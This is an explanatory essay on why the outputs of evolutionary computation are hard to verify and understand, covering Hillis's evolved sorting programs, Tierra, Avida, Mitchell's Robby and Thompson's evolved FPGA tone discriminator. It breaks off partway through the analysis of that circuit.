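# Understanding and verifying what evolutionary computation produces

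## What is evolved, and what does it mean to check it?

Evolutionary computation is a family of methods for producing programs, circuits, controllers and other working structures by repeated variation and selection. An evolutionary algorithm starts from a set of candidate solutions, usually random ones, makes altered copies of them, and keeps the candidates that score or reproduce best. People choose the raw material and the scoring method but don't design the result's internal organisation, so anyone who wants to use or study the result has to find out afterwards whether it does its job, and how.

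It is possible to see all of an evolved program's code without understanding why it works. Danny Hillis, the computer scientist who designed the Connection Machine, a parallel computer, describes this in *Recreating evolution inside a computer*, a Web of Stories interview recorded in 2016. He recalls evolving programs that sorted numbers much more efficiently than any he could write. He could see every line of their code but could not explain why that sequence of instructions should sort anything. He had told much the same story in *Close to the Singularity*, a chapter from a 1995 book, about a program for alphabetical order, which he called "absolutely perfect" at its task and also "obscure, weird".

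Hillis prints no listing in either account, so readers cannot judge how unreadable or how perfect the programs were. But the general point, that a complete description of a thing does not by itself explain it, does not depend on a listing. Hillis makes the comparison with the roundworm *C. elegans*. Biologists know each of its few hundred neurons and how they connect, but by his account they still cannot say how the worm works.

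### One turn of the loop

The procedure Hillis described in 1995 begins with a hundred million random sequences of instructions. The computer runs them all and keeps the 10 percent that came closest to sorting. It then makes new programs by exchanging subroutines between pairs of survivors, introduces some random changes, and repeats the process for many generations, each lasting a few milliseconds.

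The same loop fits on a page if the problem is small enough. Suppose the task is to find the whole number between 0 and 31 whose square is largest. The answer is obviously 31, which makes it easy to see what the algorithm is doing. Lecture slides from Purdue University start with a population of four random five-digit binary strings:

| String | Number | Score (its square) | Share of total score | Expected copies among four parents |
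| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 01101 | 13 | 169 | 0.144 | 0.58 |
| 11000 | 24 | 576 | 0.492 | 1.97 |
| 01000 | 8 | 64 | 0.055 | 0.22 |
| 10011 | 19 | 361 | 0.309 | 1.23 |

Computing the scores is the evaluation step. For selection, the algorithm draws four parents at random, with each string's chance proportional to its score. A typical draw takes 11000 twice, takes 01101 and 10011 once each, and leaves out 01000.

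Variation comes next. TJHSST's *Worksheet on a Simulation of a Genetic Algorithm*, a school exercise with the same strings, cuts 01101 and 11000 after the fourth digit and swaps the tails, which gives 01100 and 11001. It cuts the other pair, 11000 and 10011, after the second digit and gets 11011 and 10000. The four children stand for 12, 25, 27 and 16, with scores of 144, 625, 729 and 256. In one generation, the average score rises from 292.5 to 438.5 and the best from 576 to 729. The algorithm also mutates strings by flipping digits with a small probability. Flipping the middle digit of 11011, for example, would give 11111, which stands for 31. The algorithm then evaluates the new strings and repeats the process until a candidate scores well enough or it reaches its computing limit.

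Much of this is deliberately left to chance. *What is an Evolutionary Algorithm?*, a textbook chapter by Eiben and Smith, explains that weak candidates often keep a small chance of becoming parents because a greedier search can get stuck on a solution that is merely better than its near neighbours. The chapter also points out that selection uses only the scores. A candidate therefore gains nothing by being short, tidy or easy to follow unless somebody has included those qualities in the score.

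### Genotype, phenotype and fitness

The field borrows its vocabulary from biology. The genotype is the encoded description that the algorithm varies and passes on, and the phenotype is the working structure or behaviour it produces. The fitness function is the measurement the algorithm uses to rank candidates, and the evaluator is the program or apparatus that runs a candidate and returns its score. In the example above, 11000 is a genotype, the number 24 is its phenotype, and squaring is the fitness function.

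Each genotype leads to one phenotype and one score, at least when the evaluator is noise-free. But *What is an Evolutionary Algorithm?* notes that different genotypes can give the same phenotype, and quite different phenotypes can earn the same score. So even a high score is not enough to determine which of the possible mechanisms produced it.

Genetic algorithms traditionally use bit strings like these, which suit problems that can be reduced to a series of yes-or-no choices. Genetic programming evolves executable programs or formulas, commonly represented as trees. The formula (x + 3) × y is a tree with the multiplication at the top and the addition on a branch below it. Recombination swaps branches between two trees. Other researchers evolve machine code, the sequence of instructions that a processor executes. For a neural network, the genotype can be a list of weights, real numbers that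 set how strongly each unit influences the next.

The phenotype can also be a physical object. A field-programmable gate array is a chip whose wiring depends on a string of bits the user loads. Freethought Blogs' *Artificial evolution looks an awful lot like the natural kind* (2007) describes how Adrian Thompson evolved such strings until the chip could tell two tones apart.

Cellular automata are at the abstract end. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells, each of which updates its state from the states of its neighbours by a fixed rule. The rule is the genotype, and the pattern produced by applying it repeatedly is the phenotype. Wolfram Institute's *Why Does Biological Evolution Work?*, from 2024, uses these rules in a nearly minimal version of the evolutionary loop, with a single rule in place of a population. The procedure changes one randomly chosen entry in the rule, keeps the change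 if the resulting pattern lasts at least as long as before without going on for ever, and otherwise discards it. Even this procedure can get from a rule under which every pattern dies at once to rules that produce long-lived, elaborate patterns. A companion piece, Wolfram Institute's *Foundations of Biological Evolution*, scores patterns by height and then by width, and gets patterns suited to each measure.

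The distance between genotype and phenotype affects what a reader can learn from reading an evolved result. An evolved formula is itself the working solution, while a rule table or a chip's configuration is a set of instructions for making one, so the reader may still have to run it to learn anything about its behaviour.

### Evolution without a set goal

In every case so far, somebody wrote down a score. Thomas Ray, a biologist then at the University of Delaware, argued in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991) that selection by criteria fixed in advance could never be as creative as natural selection. He built a system called Tierra that has no fitness function. Its digital organisms are programs that copy themselves with errors and compete for computing time and memory, and those that reproduce persist.

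Ray wrote the ancestor by hand. It is 80 instructions long and does nothing except copy itself. It finds its beginning and end by searching for marker patterns, then subtracts one address from the other to get its length. It requests a block of memory of that size, copies itself there one instruction at a time, and divides, which gives the daughter its own processor. The first copy takes 839 executed instructions. The organisms live in a block of memory that Ray called the soup, which has room for 60,000 instructions. A scheduler called the slicer gives each organism a short turn on the processor. When the soup is about 80 per cent full, at around 375 organisms, a routine called the reaper starts removing them, mostly the oldest and those whose instructions keep producing errors.

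Variation comes from faults that Ray built in. The system flips one bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied, or about one error in every 12 to 31 offspring of an 80-instruction organism. It also flips bits in the soup at a slower background rate. Nearly every such change would be fatal in ordinary machine code, so Ray designed a language that tolerates mutation better. It has only 32 instructions, and none of them contains a numerical address. Instead, a jump instruction carries a short pattern, and execution moves to the nearest complementary pattern. An organism may not write over its neighbours, but it may execute their code, and some descendants in Tierra came to reproduce by running a neighbour's copying routine.

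Ray did not set shrinking as a goal, but he designed the environment that favoured it, including how the slicer shares out time. He says that equal turns favour small programs, while turns that grow with an organism's length can remove or reverse that bias.

In Avida, people explicitly set some of the goals. Charles Ofria, C. Titus Brown and Chris Adami began work on it in 1993, after Adami had tried giving Tierra's organisms extra processor time whenever they output the sum of two of their inputs. As Ofria and Wilke describe in *Avida*, each organism has its own simulated processor and memory, and its genome is a sequence of instructions drawn, by default, from a set of 26. Any sequence is a legal program, though it may do nothing useful. Organisms must still copy themselves to persist, and a newborn usually replaces another organism. But the experimenter can also reward particular computations,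 which in the default environment are nine logic operations. An organism that performs one of them gets a faster processor, so it executes more instructions in the same period and can leave more offspring. Avida remains in use. CSIC's *Avida*, a page from a group at Spain's national research council, presents an extended version for studying how hosts and parasites evolve together.

### Testing, verification, interpretation, validation

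Sorting three numbers is a small enough task to show what checking an evolved program involves. Suppose an evolutionary algorithm has produced a routine that compares the first two numbers, swaps them if they are in the wrong order, does the same with the second and third, and stops.

Testing means running the program on some inputs and examining the outputs. The routine returns 1, 2, 3 when given either 2, 1, 3 or 3, 1, 2. An evaluator that used only those two lists would give it a perfect score.

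Verification means establishing that a structure meets its specification, which is a statement of what it must do on every permitted input. Suppose the specification is that, for any three different numbers, the routine returns them in ascending order. The routine only compares and swaps, so only the order of the inputs matters, and there are six possible orders. Running all six reveals two failures: 2, 3, 1 and 3, 2, 1 both come out as 2, 1, 3. Testing only two of the six orders, picked at random, would have a 40 per cent chance of missing both failures.

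An interpretation is an account of how a structure works that is good enough to predict the effect of changing it. The two comparisons move the largest number to the end wherever it starts, but they move the smallest number at most one place to the left. So the routine must fail exactly when the smallest number starts last, as the six runs showed. The account also predicts that comparing the first two numbers again as a final step will repair the routine. This added comparison corrects both failing orders and leaves the other four correctly sorted.

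Validation means checking whether the specification captures what people wanted. If the specification had required only that the output never decrease from left to right, a program that overwrote all three numbers with the first one would satisfy it on every input. The program would be useless even with a sound proof that it met the specification. In an evolutionary algorithm, the fitness function needs the same scrutiny because it defines what counts as an improvement during the search.

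Digital organisms in Tierra have no specification to meet beyond reproduction. An organism with living descendants has already met it, so there is little left to verify, but how the organism reproduces is still an open question. Avida also rewards organisms for computing logic operations, so there is more to verify, namely whether an organism computes an operation correctly on all inputs or only did so on the numbers it happened to receive.

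Unlike the faulty three-number routine, which is easy to interpret, Hillis's sorting programs had good results but no interpretation. It is less clear whether he had also verified them. Asked how he knows that such a program will work, he answers, "In the sorting case, I test it." But sixteen different numbers can arrive in about 21 trillion orders, and a program that failed on one order in a billion would pass a million random tests 999 times out of 1,000. Hillis recalls sorting programs that were "pretty good but not perfect" and improved once he also evolved test cases to expose their bugs. *Co-evolving parasites improve simulated evolution as an optimization procedure* (Hillis, 1990) notes that a complete check is feasible for sorting networks, a restricted kind of sorting program, but such a check would show only that the network sorts, without explaining how.

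Hillis did not think the missing explanation was a reason to distrust an evolved program. He argued in 1995 that passengers on an aeroplane flown by such a program would be in the same position as they are now, because a human pilot is also the product of an evolutionary process and nobody understands how a pilot's mind works either. He said he had more confidence in the pilot than in the carefully engineered aeroplane. The comparison is a fair reply to anyone who demands an explanation before trusting anything, but it is a weaker argument for trusting a particular evolved program. Confidence in a pilot is based on the records of many other pilots, who are built much alike and have flown in similar conditions. An evolved program may well be the only one of its kind, in which case its own test results are the only record. Anyone who wants to rely on it outside the conditions of those tests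 needs either a proof that covers the new conditions or an explanation of the mechanism good enough to predict where it would fail.

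## Why are evolved structures hard to understand?

In *Understanding non-modular functionality*, the philosophers Kuorikoski and Pöyhönen (2013) argue that evolved designs are hard to understand partly because they often lack parts that a person could change one at a time without disturbing the rest. They think human explanation depends on having such parts. On their account, the difficulty is not only that evolved designs are unfamiliar, as the common description of evolution as a tinkerer patching together whatever is at hand would suggest.

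They start by defining understanding as the ability to draw correct conclusions about something, rather than as a feeling. Following the philosopher James Woodward, they hold that the conclusions that matter for explanation are those about what would happen if something were different. For example, someone who understands a bicycle can say what will happen if the chain comes off. The account of the three-number sorting routine above also provides this kind of understanding, because it predicted that one extra comparison would repair the routine.

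We can answer questions about what a change to a system would do only if its effects stay contained. Suppose that in a model, raising A raises B, but in the real system, raising A also alters the connection between B and C. The model's predictions about C will then be wrong until we add the side effect. But if every small change has side effects all over the system, and no description at any level can capture them, nobody can answer such questions. Kuorikoski and Pöyhönen therefore conclude that modularity is necessary for understanding.

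In 1962, Herbert Simon called a system nearly decomposable if each part's behaviour depends more on what is inside it than on its interactions with other parts. He thought that limited minds can understand only systems of this kind, because they can study one part at a time and ignore most of the interactions. Scientists rely on near decomposability when they explain a complicated ability. They break the ability into simpler operations, break the system into components, and try to match the operations to the components.

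Finally, selection doesn't produce separable parts unless something rewards them. Because selection acts only on total performance, a rule that helps with three jobs does at least as well as three separate rules with one job each. And if the task never changes, strategies that rely heavily on fixed features of the environment will do well.

This premise applies to evolution under particular conditions, not to all evolution. The online essay *Evolution of Modularity* calls the typical products of genetic algorithms a mess, but points out that organisms are modular in many ways. For example, proteins have subunits that keep working when fused to other proteins. Kuorikoski and Pöyhönen accept that conditions matter, and cite Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon, who evolved modular solutions by changing the goal during the run.

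### Robby the can collector

Their example is Robby, a simulated robot from *Complexity*, a 2009 book by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell. Robby moves around a 10-by-10 grid littered with soda cans and has to pick up as many as possible in a fixed number of steps, originally 200. It can detect only its own square and the four next to it. Each of the five can be empty, contain a can or be a wall, so there are 3⁵ = 243 possible views.

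Robby has no memory, so its whole strategy is a table with one entry per view. Each entry is a digit that stands for one of seven actions: step north, south, east or west, step in a random direction, try to pick up a can, or do nothing. The 243 digits are the genotype, and there are about 10²⁰⁵ possible genotypes.

Kuorikoski and Pöyhönen repeated Mitchell's simulation, starting from random tables and scoring each one over several trials. After the 800th generation, the best tables began to outscore a simple strategy that a human had programmed, and they finished with 480 points to its 420.

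Some of the highly evolved Robbys sometimes walk away from a can they are standing on, leaving it as a marker. This looks like a mistake, but Robby has no memory, so the can is the only record that there are more cans on that side.

An example with three cans in a row and Robby on the middle one shows how this can help. The four rules below are illustrative and are not part of the evolved table. The squares to the north and south stay empty.

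| Robby's square | West | East | Action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| can | can | can | step west |
| can | empty | can | pick up |
| empty | empty | can | step east |
| can | empty | empty | pick up |

Robby steps west and picks up the can there, steps back east and picks up the middle can, then steps east again and picks up the last one. If it had picked up the middle can before going west, it would have ended up next to an empty square with the third can out of view.

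If we change the third rule to "step north", Robby wanders off after collecting the western can and the marker is useless. This makes the first rule a bad one, even though it hasn't changed. The third rule also matters when there are no markers, because it applies whenever the only can in view is to the east.

The evolved tables have the same problem on a larger scale. In the best Robby of generation 1,500, the marker strategy varied slightly with Robby's surroundings. Kuorikoski and Pöyhönen describe it as a collection of sub-strategies that evolved independently, and no gene or self-contained group of genes encodes it.

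It also overlaps with what Kuorikoski and Pöyhönen call a vacuum-cleaner strategy. Once much of the board is empty, Robby follows the walls, turns inward when it detects a can, cleans up there (using markers if possible), and goes straight back to the south wall. Changing one strategy affects how well the other works. Both also depend on the board. When Kuorikoski and Pöyhönen added a few randomly placed walls, this Robby's average score collapsed, though they don't say how far it fell.

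### Does Robby prove the point?

No gene holds the marker strategy, but that can't be what makes the evolved Robby hard to understand. The rule "pick up a can if you are on one, otherwise step towards one you can detect, otherwise move at random" would also fill 243 entries if translated into Robby's format, and no single gene would hold "step towards a can". Yet anybody can understand that rule, because one sentence determines nearly every entry.

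Kuorikoski and Pöyhönen deny that a compact description amounts to understanding, so they would probably resist the idea that the evolved table is hard to understand because nobody has a short description of it. They could reply that the sentence helps only because it names three operations that a person can vary separately.

How hard a strategy is to understand also depends on the question. Kuorikoski and Pöyhönen note that each digit is perfectly modular with respect to Robby's next move, since changing it changes only what he does in one situation. Predicting how the change affects the score is harder, even for a simple human-written strategy. Few people could say, without running that strategy, how many points Robby would lose by ignoring cans to the north. They could be fairly confident that he would lose some, whereas with the evolved strategy even the direction of the effect may be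 unclear.

The collapse on boards with extra walls has more than one possible explanation. On the original board, Robby never stands on a wall and never has walls on opposite sides, so it can meet only 128 of the 243 views. The digits for the other 115 views had no effect during evolution, so selection never tested them. If an extra wall fills a square in the second row from the edge, the square between it and the edge has walls on two opposite sides, and an untested digit determines what Robby does there. Some of the lost points may therefore come from gaps in the training conditions, which could hurt a modular design just as much.

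Robby may lose other points because a stray wall looks exactly like the edge of the board, which the vacuum-cleaner strategy relies on following. Anyone who knew the strategy could have predicted trouble before the test. That prediction is a rough but correct answer to a what-if question, and it comes from an interpretation that Kuorikoski and Pöyhönen call insufficient for understanding Robby's whole behaviour. We can therefore understand the evolved Robby in part.

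Kuorikoski and Pöyhönen conclude that evolution can create designs "in principle beyond the understanding of unaided cognitive beings". They don't extend this conclusion to a person using a computer. If understanding is the ability to answer what-if questions, there is no reason to test the person alone, so they count the human and the computer together as the one who understands. They don't think the feeling of understanding, which only the human can have, is what matters.

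The pair would work quite well for Robby. Each of his 128 usable digits has six alternatives, which makes 768 single changes, and a computer could try every one on thousands of boards. It could also try the nearly 300,000 combinations of two changes. There are about 74 million combinations of three, and the number keeps growing as more changes are combined.

However, this reply may count too much as understanding. Anyone who can run one of Hillis's sorting programs can delete an instruction and see what happens. By that standard, Hillis and his computer together understood the programs that he said he couldn't explain. A stricter standard would require the person and computer to predict the result of a change before running it, or to say on which new boards the old results still hold. The exhaustive list of 768 changes wouldn't help much with that, since every entry comes from boards without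 extra walls.

The example shows that rules in even a very simple evolved system can interact so strongly that a person working alone can't understand the system. It doesn't show that every evolved design is this hard to understand, or that a person with good tools can only look up results.

### Unfamiliarity and history

Robby's strategy is hard to understand partly because it is unfamiliar. Walking away from a can looks stupid until someone points out the marker strategy, and then it is obvious. But even someone who has studied Robby's table for years, and no longer finds anything in it strange, can't work out in their head how changing one digit will affect the score. That difficulty comes from interactions between the rules.

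Path dependence, another common explanation, can explain why a run ended with one design rather than another, but it doesn't by itself explain why that design is hard to understand. Early chance events can determine which of several good solutions a search settles on, and Kuorikoski and Pöyhönen note that different runs may settle on different ones. The decomposition a human designer would choose is only one of many possibilities, but chance could equally well have led to a design with neat, separable parts.

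The Wolfram Institute study of evolving cellular automata includes a case in which evolutionary history plays no role. Besides evolving rules, the study included an exhaustive search of a small family of roughly 2 billion rules, in which each cell is black or white and depends on the cells up to two places away on either side. About 75 million of these rules give patterns that eventually die out, and the longest-lived pattern lasts 308 steps. The patterns that last longer than 100 steps look ornate, and because the search was exhaustive, we know the family contains no plainer pattern that lasts as long. Stephen Wolfram, the computer scientist who wrote the study, concludes that the complexity comes from "computational necessity" and not from accidents during evolution.

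This is decent evidence that complicated results don't require history. But "ornate" is a judgement made by looking at pictures, and the family is tiny. A larger family could include a regular design that simply counts to a large number and stops. Wolfram allows that a simple engineering solution may exist in cases where adaptive evolution finds something complicated, and in those cases the search process does matter.

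### Outcomes that only a run can reveal

Wolfram has a more general reason to expect evolved things to be hard to understand. He calls a process computationally irreducible if no method can find its outcome much faster than carrying out every step. A formula can give the landing point of a thrown ball without tracing its flight, but he believes no such shortcut is possible for many cellular automata.

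In his model of evolution, the rule table for an automaton with three colours and nearest neighbours has only 26 free entries, yet one such rule produces a pattern that lasts 10,863 steps and then vanishes. Samples of 100 steps taken at intervals show no obvious sign that it will end. Another pattern behaves less regularly for 7,129 steps before settling into a six-step cycle. No general method can decide in advance whether such a pattern will ever die out, and this limit also affects proofs about evolved programs.

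According to the Wolfram Institute study, evolution produces irreducible processes because selection is coarse. Selecting on one number, such as the lifetime, doesn't filter out processes with complicated internal workings, which are common among simple rules. This agrees with Kuorikoski and Pöyhönen's point about total performance, although here the difficulty comes from the length of a computation, not from interactions between parts.

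The same study also gives a reason to expect that we can partly explain evolved structures. According to Wolfram, anyone who identifies a mechanism has found a "pocket of computational reducibility", a regularity that allows a shorter description. If a pattern lasts long because it keeps producing a few robust shapes, that fact explains its long life, even if we still have to run it to find its exact lifetime. Wolfram has the impression that highly evolved rules show more of this apparent mechanism than rules picked at random, but he says it isn't clear how different they really are.

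There are good reasons not to rely heavily on irreducibility as an explanation. Wolfram presumes that most of these automata are irreducible based on a broad principle he proposed, but the long runs don't rule out an undiscovered shortcut. *Setting the Demons Loose*, a paper in the philosophy of science, argues that computational irreducibility doesn't guarantee unpredictability or emergence. Irreducibility also doesn't account for the difficulty of understanding Robby. A 200-step trial takes almost no time to run, so Robby's behavior is easy to predict by simulation, but the strategy is still hard to explain.

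The philosopher Mark Bedau reached a similar idea while trying to define "emergence" in the study of complex systems. In *Weak Emergence*, Bedau (1997) considers a system made of small parts that follow known rules. A large-scale state of that system is weakly emergent if it follows from the rules and the external conditions, including the starting state, but simulation is the only way to derive it.

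Bedau's main example is the Game of Life, a cellular automaton on a square grid. A live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. One starting pattern of five live cells, called the R pentomino, spreads wildly and scatters debris. In *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence*, Bedau reports that it settles down after 1,103 steps, within an area of 51 by 109 cells, and says that the only way to learn this is to let the game play out.

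Bedau argues that this does not depend on human limitations. Even an imaginary calculator of superhuman speed would have to go through the steps, only faster. He therefore takes weak emergence to be a fact about which derivations exist, whether or not anyone has found them.

Several philosophers doubt this. *Strengthening Weak Emergence* reports Wilson's objection that a definition based on what one cannot derive can only describe what somebody knows. *Varieties of Emergence* instead calls a phenomenon weakly emergent if it is unexpected given the low-level principles. This definition depends on what people expect, so a phenomenon could stop being emergent as they learn more. *Is Weak Emergence Just in the Mind?* addresses such objections and ties weak emergence to explanations that resist compression.

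Simulation is also less distinct from other reasoning than the definition of weak emergence implies. A simulation of the R pentomino can show what the grid looks like at step 1,103. But concluding that the debris will never grow again requires noticing that it consists of patterns that stay fixed or repeat, which is a small proof rather than another simulation step. Bedau accepts that weak emergence comes in degrees.

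The most useful part of Bedau's work for the question of understanding is probably a pair of variations on the Game of Life. In one, births and survival both require exactly three live neighbours, and every starting pattern quickly shrinks to a few fixed or blinking remnants. In the other, both require exactly two, and almost every pattern spreads into endless chaos. Bedau counts both systems as weakly emergent because the exact remnants or chaos can be found only by running them. But after a little experimenting anyone can predict the broad outcome, which even large changes to the starting pattern don't affect.

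So a system can be weakly emergent and still support reliable answers to many what-if questions. Conversely, Bedau warns that a derivation by simulation may be so detailed and unstructured that nobody can grasp how it works, and may hide a simpler explanation on a larger scale. We may need to run an evolved structure to predict its exact behaviour, but need something quite different to explain it.

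### Simulations as opaque thought experiments

Researchers in artificial life, who build lifelike systems in software, often want to learn about evolution in general, not just about one evolved program. They then face the same difficulty in understanding the entire simulation. Ray wrote every rule of Tierra, but no one can tell just by watching which of those rules caused organisms to start using their neighbours' copying code.

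Di Paolo, Noble and Bullock (2000) compare simulations to thought experiments in *Simulation models as opaque thought experiments*. In an ordinary thought experiment, a person starts from assumptions and reasons out what follows. A simulation's results also follow from its assumptions, but not in a way that anyone can see. Researchers therefore still have to explain the results, by studying the simulation, before the results can teach them much about the world.

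Beisbart (2021) notes that philosophers of science became preoccupied with opacity mainly because of Paul Humphreys. Humphreys argued that the relation between a simulation's inputs and outputs is opaque, roughly because nobody can know all the computational steps. That seems right for a long run of Tierra, but Bedau's variations suggest that one can learn which assumptions matter without knowing every step.

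One objection is that thought experiments convince people because people can follow them, so it may be misleading to call something a thought experiment if its steps are hidden. *Scientific Models and Thought Experiments* (El Skaf and Stuart, 2025) describes a related argument by El Skaf and Imbert that thought experiments and computational models can sometimes do the same job, but aren't interchangeable as sources of knowledge.

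Mayo-Wilson and Zollman (2021) are more optimistic in *The computational philosophy*. They think that simulations serve many of the same purposes as thought experiments, some of them better, and that writing the code instils good habits of thought. One likely benefit is that a programmer must make every assumption explicit for the program to run. This makes the premises clearer, but it doesn't make it easier to see how they lead to the conclusion.

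Other researchers want artificial life to provide more than thought experiments. They hold that digital organisms supply new empirical data about life, which could help separate its essential features from accidents of life on Earth. *Empiricism in Artificial Life* (Silverman and Bullock, 2004) discusses the objection that this can't work without an agreed definition of life, and compares artificial life with more orthodox scientific tools that also depend heavily on theory. Even if digital organisms do supply such data, researchers still have to explain how they work, just as a biologist who finds a strange new organism in a pond still has to find out how it lives.

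What explaining a simulation involves is easiest to see in the Wolfram Institute model, where changing an assumption takes little effort. Wolfram tried populations of up to 50 rules, recombined pairs of rules, and allowed small temporary losses of fitness. None of this made a dramatic difference to the results. But when he demanded that every single mutation improve the lifetime, evolution stopped at once with two colours and after one step with three. Mutations that leave the lifetime unchanged are therefore essential when changes come one at a time, because they can accumulate until one more change produces an improvement. (Allowing two or three mutations at once also got the process moving again.)

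*Cooperation guides evolution in a minimal model of biological evolution* (Houghton, 2025) changes a different assumption. It scores groups of three-state automata by either the sum or the maximum of their members' fitness, to test how cooperation can drive the evolution of complex traits. Experiments like these can explain why evolution succeeds in the model even if no one understands how a particular pattern lasts 10,863 steps.

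## How was an evolved circuit taken apart?

Robby and the cellular automata run entirely on rules that people wrote, but a circuit evolved on a real chip also depends on the chip's physics, which nobody has fully described. The most famous example is a tone discriminator that Adrian Thompson evolved at the University of Sussex in the 1990s. He and his colleague Paul Layzell later took it apart and explained most of how it works, but could not identify the main physical effect it relies on.

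Researchers call this approach intrinsic hardware evolution, because every candidate runs on real hardware while the algorithm scores it. In extrinsic evolution, a computer simulates the candidates and people build only the winner. Layzell (1998), in *The ‘Evolvable Motherboard’*, points out that circuits evolved extrinsically are easy to analyse, since a simulator contains only known physical properties and can display the signal at any point. His example is an oscillator that Thompson evolved in a simulation of 100 logic gates. Each gate responded in about a nanosecond, yet the circuit oscillated with a period of 0.25 milliseconds. Analysis showed that it combined two fast oscillations of nearly equal frequency, and the small difference between them produced the slow one. Circuits evolved on a real chip are harder to analyse, because test equipment can't reach most of the internal parts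 and the circuit may use properties that the simulator leaves out.

### The experiment

In *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, Thompson describes evolving the discriminator on one corner of a Xilinx XC6216, a field-programmable gate array. The corner has 10 rows of 10 cells. Each cell can compute any logical function of two inputs and exchanges signals with its four nearest neighbours. It can also pass a neighbour's signal straight across while computing something else. Each cell takes 18 bits to configure, so the genotype has 1,800 bits.

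The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz square wave from a 10 kHz one, holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. This would be easy with a clock, or with a resistor and capacitor to time the input, but Thompson allowed neither. A cell responds within a few nanoseconds, while one cycle of the slower tone lasts a millisecond. The circuit therefore had to measure intervals roughly 100,000 times longer than the delays of its own parts, which many people thought was impossible.

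Thompson started with 50 random genotypes. To score one, a computer loaded it onto the chip and played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, while an analogue integrator added up the output voltage during each burst. The fitness was proportional to

|k₁ × (sum of the 1 kHz readings) − k₂ × (sum of the 10 kHz readings)|

A circuit therefore scored well if its average output differed between the tones, whichever tone gave the higher voltage. Thompson tuned the constants k₁ and k₂, which are nearly equal, so that a circuit that just copied its input to its output would score zero. With equal constants, the search got stuck on such circuits. He had also tried a cruder score that registered only whether the output was above or below the chip's logic threshold, but those runs failed. He stresses that the score has to reward very small improvements.

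Each new generation contained an unchanged copy of the best genotype and 49 offspring, which had an average of 2.7 flipped bits each. At five seconds per test, testing 5,000 generations of 50 candidates takes about two weeks. The whole experiment took two to three weeks.

The best of the first 50 circuits produced a constant 5 volts whatever the input. By generation 220 the best circuit roughly copied its input, and by generation 1,100 it gave an almost steady 5 volts only for the 1 kHz tone. Later circuits behaved less neatly, and at generation 2,550 the output waveforms would have looked absurd to a digital designer. A logic gate is a small group of transistors. It amplifies so strongly that its output usually ends up fully on or fully off, but gates connected in loops without a clock need not behave that way.

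By generation 2,800 the two output levels had swapped, so the 1 kHz tone now gave 0 volts. The only remaining fault was rapid glitching on the 10 kHz tone. The last stray spikes disappeared around generation 4,100. Thompson saw no further change as the run continued, and chose the best circuit of generation 5,000 for study.

### Which cells matter?

The final circuit had many feedback paths and no obvious modules. Thompson first traced every path that could lead to the output and removed everything else from the diagram, which left about half of the cells and wires.

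He then ran a search based on knockouts, which means disabling one part and measuring what changes. A program picked a random cell, clamped its output to a constant 0 or 1, and tested the circuit. If performance dropped, the program released the cell. Otherwise, it left the clamp in place and tried another cell. This gradually built the largest set of cells that could all be clamped at once without reducing performance.

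When clamped individually, some cells in the top-left corner reduced the score by too little for the program to detect, but clamping all of them together had a noticeable effect. Automatic tests of single cells would therefore have missed the whole group. Thompson had to handle these cells by hand, watching an oscilloscope for several minutes at a time to catch infrequent spikes.

The search left 32 working cells. Some had not appeared in the earlier diagram because no path of wires led from them to the output. Clamping one of these unconnected cells in the top-left corner caused only stray pulses or a slight delay when the input changed. Clamping another, at the bottom right, severely degraded the circuit, even though its function's output was not connected to anything. Two active connections also ran across that cell. Thompson suggested that these cells affected their neighbours through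 the shared power wiring or electromagnetic coupling.

### Changing the temperature and the location

The discriminator also worked on frequencies that were not used during evolution. At the chip's usual 31.2 °C, the output stayed at 5 volts for every tone above 4.5 kHz and at 0 volts for every tone below 1.6 kHz. Between those frequencies, the output switched rapidly between the two voltages, spending more time at 5 volts as the frequency rose. Both test tones were well outside this range.

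Thompson heated the chip by putting a 60-watt light bulb next to it, and cooled it by opening the laboratory windows on a breezy evening. Heat moved the zone towards higher frequencies and cold towards lower ones. At 43.0 °C the output for the 10 kHz tone dropped to 0 volts for a small fraction of the time, and at 23.5 °C the output for the 1 kHz tone had occasional pulses to 5 volts. The circuit worked perfectly within the 10-degree range of temperatures that occurred during evolution. Its sensitivity to temperature is to be expected, since its only time reference was the behaviour of components whose resistance, capacitance and delays all vary with temperature.

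Next, Thompson loaded the final population into a different 10-by-10 region of the same chip. The circuit that had been fittest lost about 7 per cent of its score, but another member of the population came within 0.1 per cent of perfect fitness there. After 100 more generations, the population had fully recovered. When he moved this new population back to the original region, its previous best circuit got worse, but another performed perfectly. The original circuit also performed worse on a different chip of the same model.

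Thompson thought the quick recovery was a reason to believe that evolution could produce sturdier circuits. He planned to test each candidate on about ten chips from separate batches, kept at different temperatures and supply voltages. He didn't claim this was certain to work, because no set of tests could include every combination of conditions.

### The analysts' tactics

In their later analysis, Thompson and Layzell wanted to know whether an engineer could rely on such a circuit for a long time, even without fully explaining it. Even a simple system can behave normally for a long period and then suddenly switch to a different mode without any outside disturbance, so a circuit with that fault could get a perfect score in a five-second test.

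They listed tactics for analysing such a circuit. An analyst can measure internal signals, or create abnormal conditions by changing the input, the temperature or the supply voltage, replacing parts, or injecting signals from outside. Attaching a probe to measure a signal adds an electrical load that may disturb the circuit or stop it working. An analyst may be able to treat some parts of the circuit mathematically even if the whole is intractable.

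The analyst can also simulate the circuit, or rebuild it from separate components whose signals are easier to reach. If either copy fails, the original probably depends on something the copy lacks. Power consumption and radio emissions help show when signals inside the chip are changing. Finally, slightly different circuits from the same population may reveal a mechanism they share. The circuit's ancestors may also reveal it, because a mechanism can be plainer before later generations refine it.

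### Static during the pulse

Thompson and Layzell began by treating each cell as an ordinary logic gate. They drew the circuit as a logic diagram with three parts, A, B and C. The diagram contained several feedback loops, so they didn't expect ordinary logic to account for everything.

In many of the gates, one input can fix the output regardless of the other. For example, an OR gate outputs 1 whenever its first input is 1. If the second input comes from a feedback loop, that loop has no effect while the first input stays at 1. A high input to the evolved circuit sets off a cascade of these fixed outputs, which breaks every loop in parts A and B. Within 20 nanoseconds, both parts settle into a fixed state and stay there until the input goes low.

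Part C supplies the output. It contains a switch that selects one of two signals. While B is static, the switch selects C's own output, which returns after about 9 nanoseconds. The signal goes through an even number of inversions on the way, so it comes back with the same value and C tends to settle.

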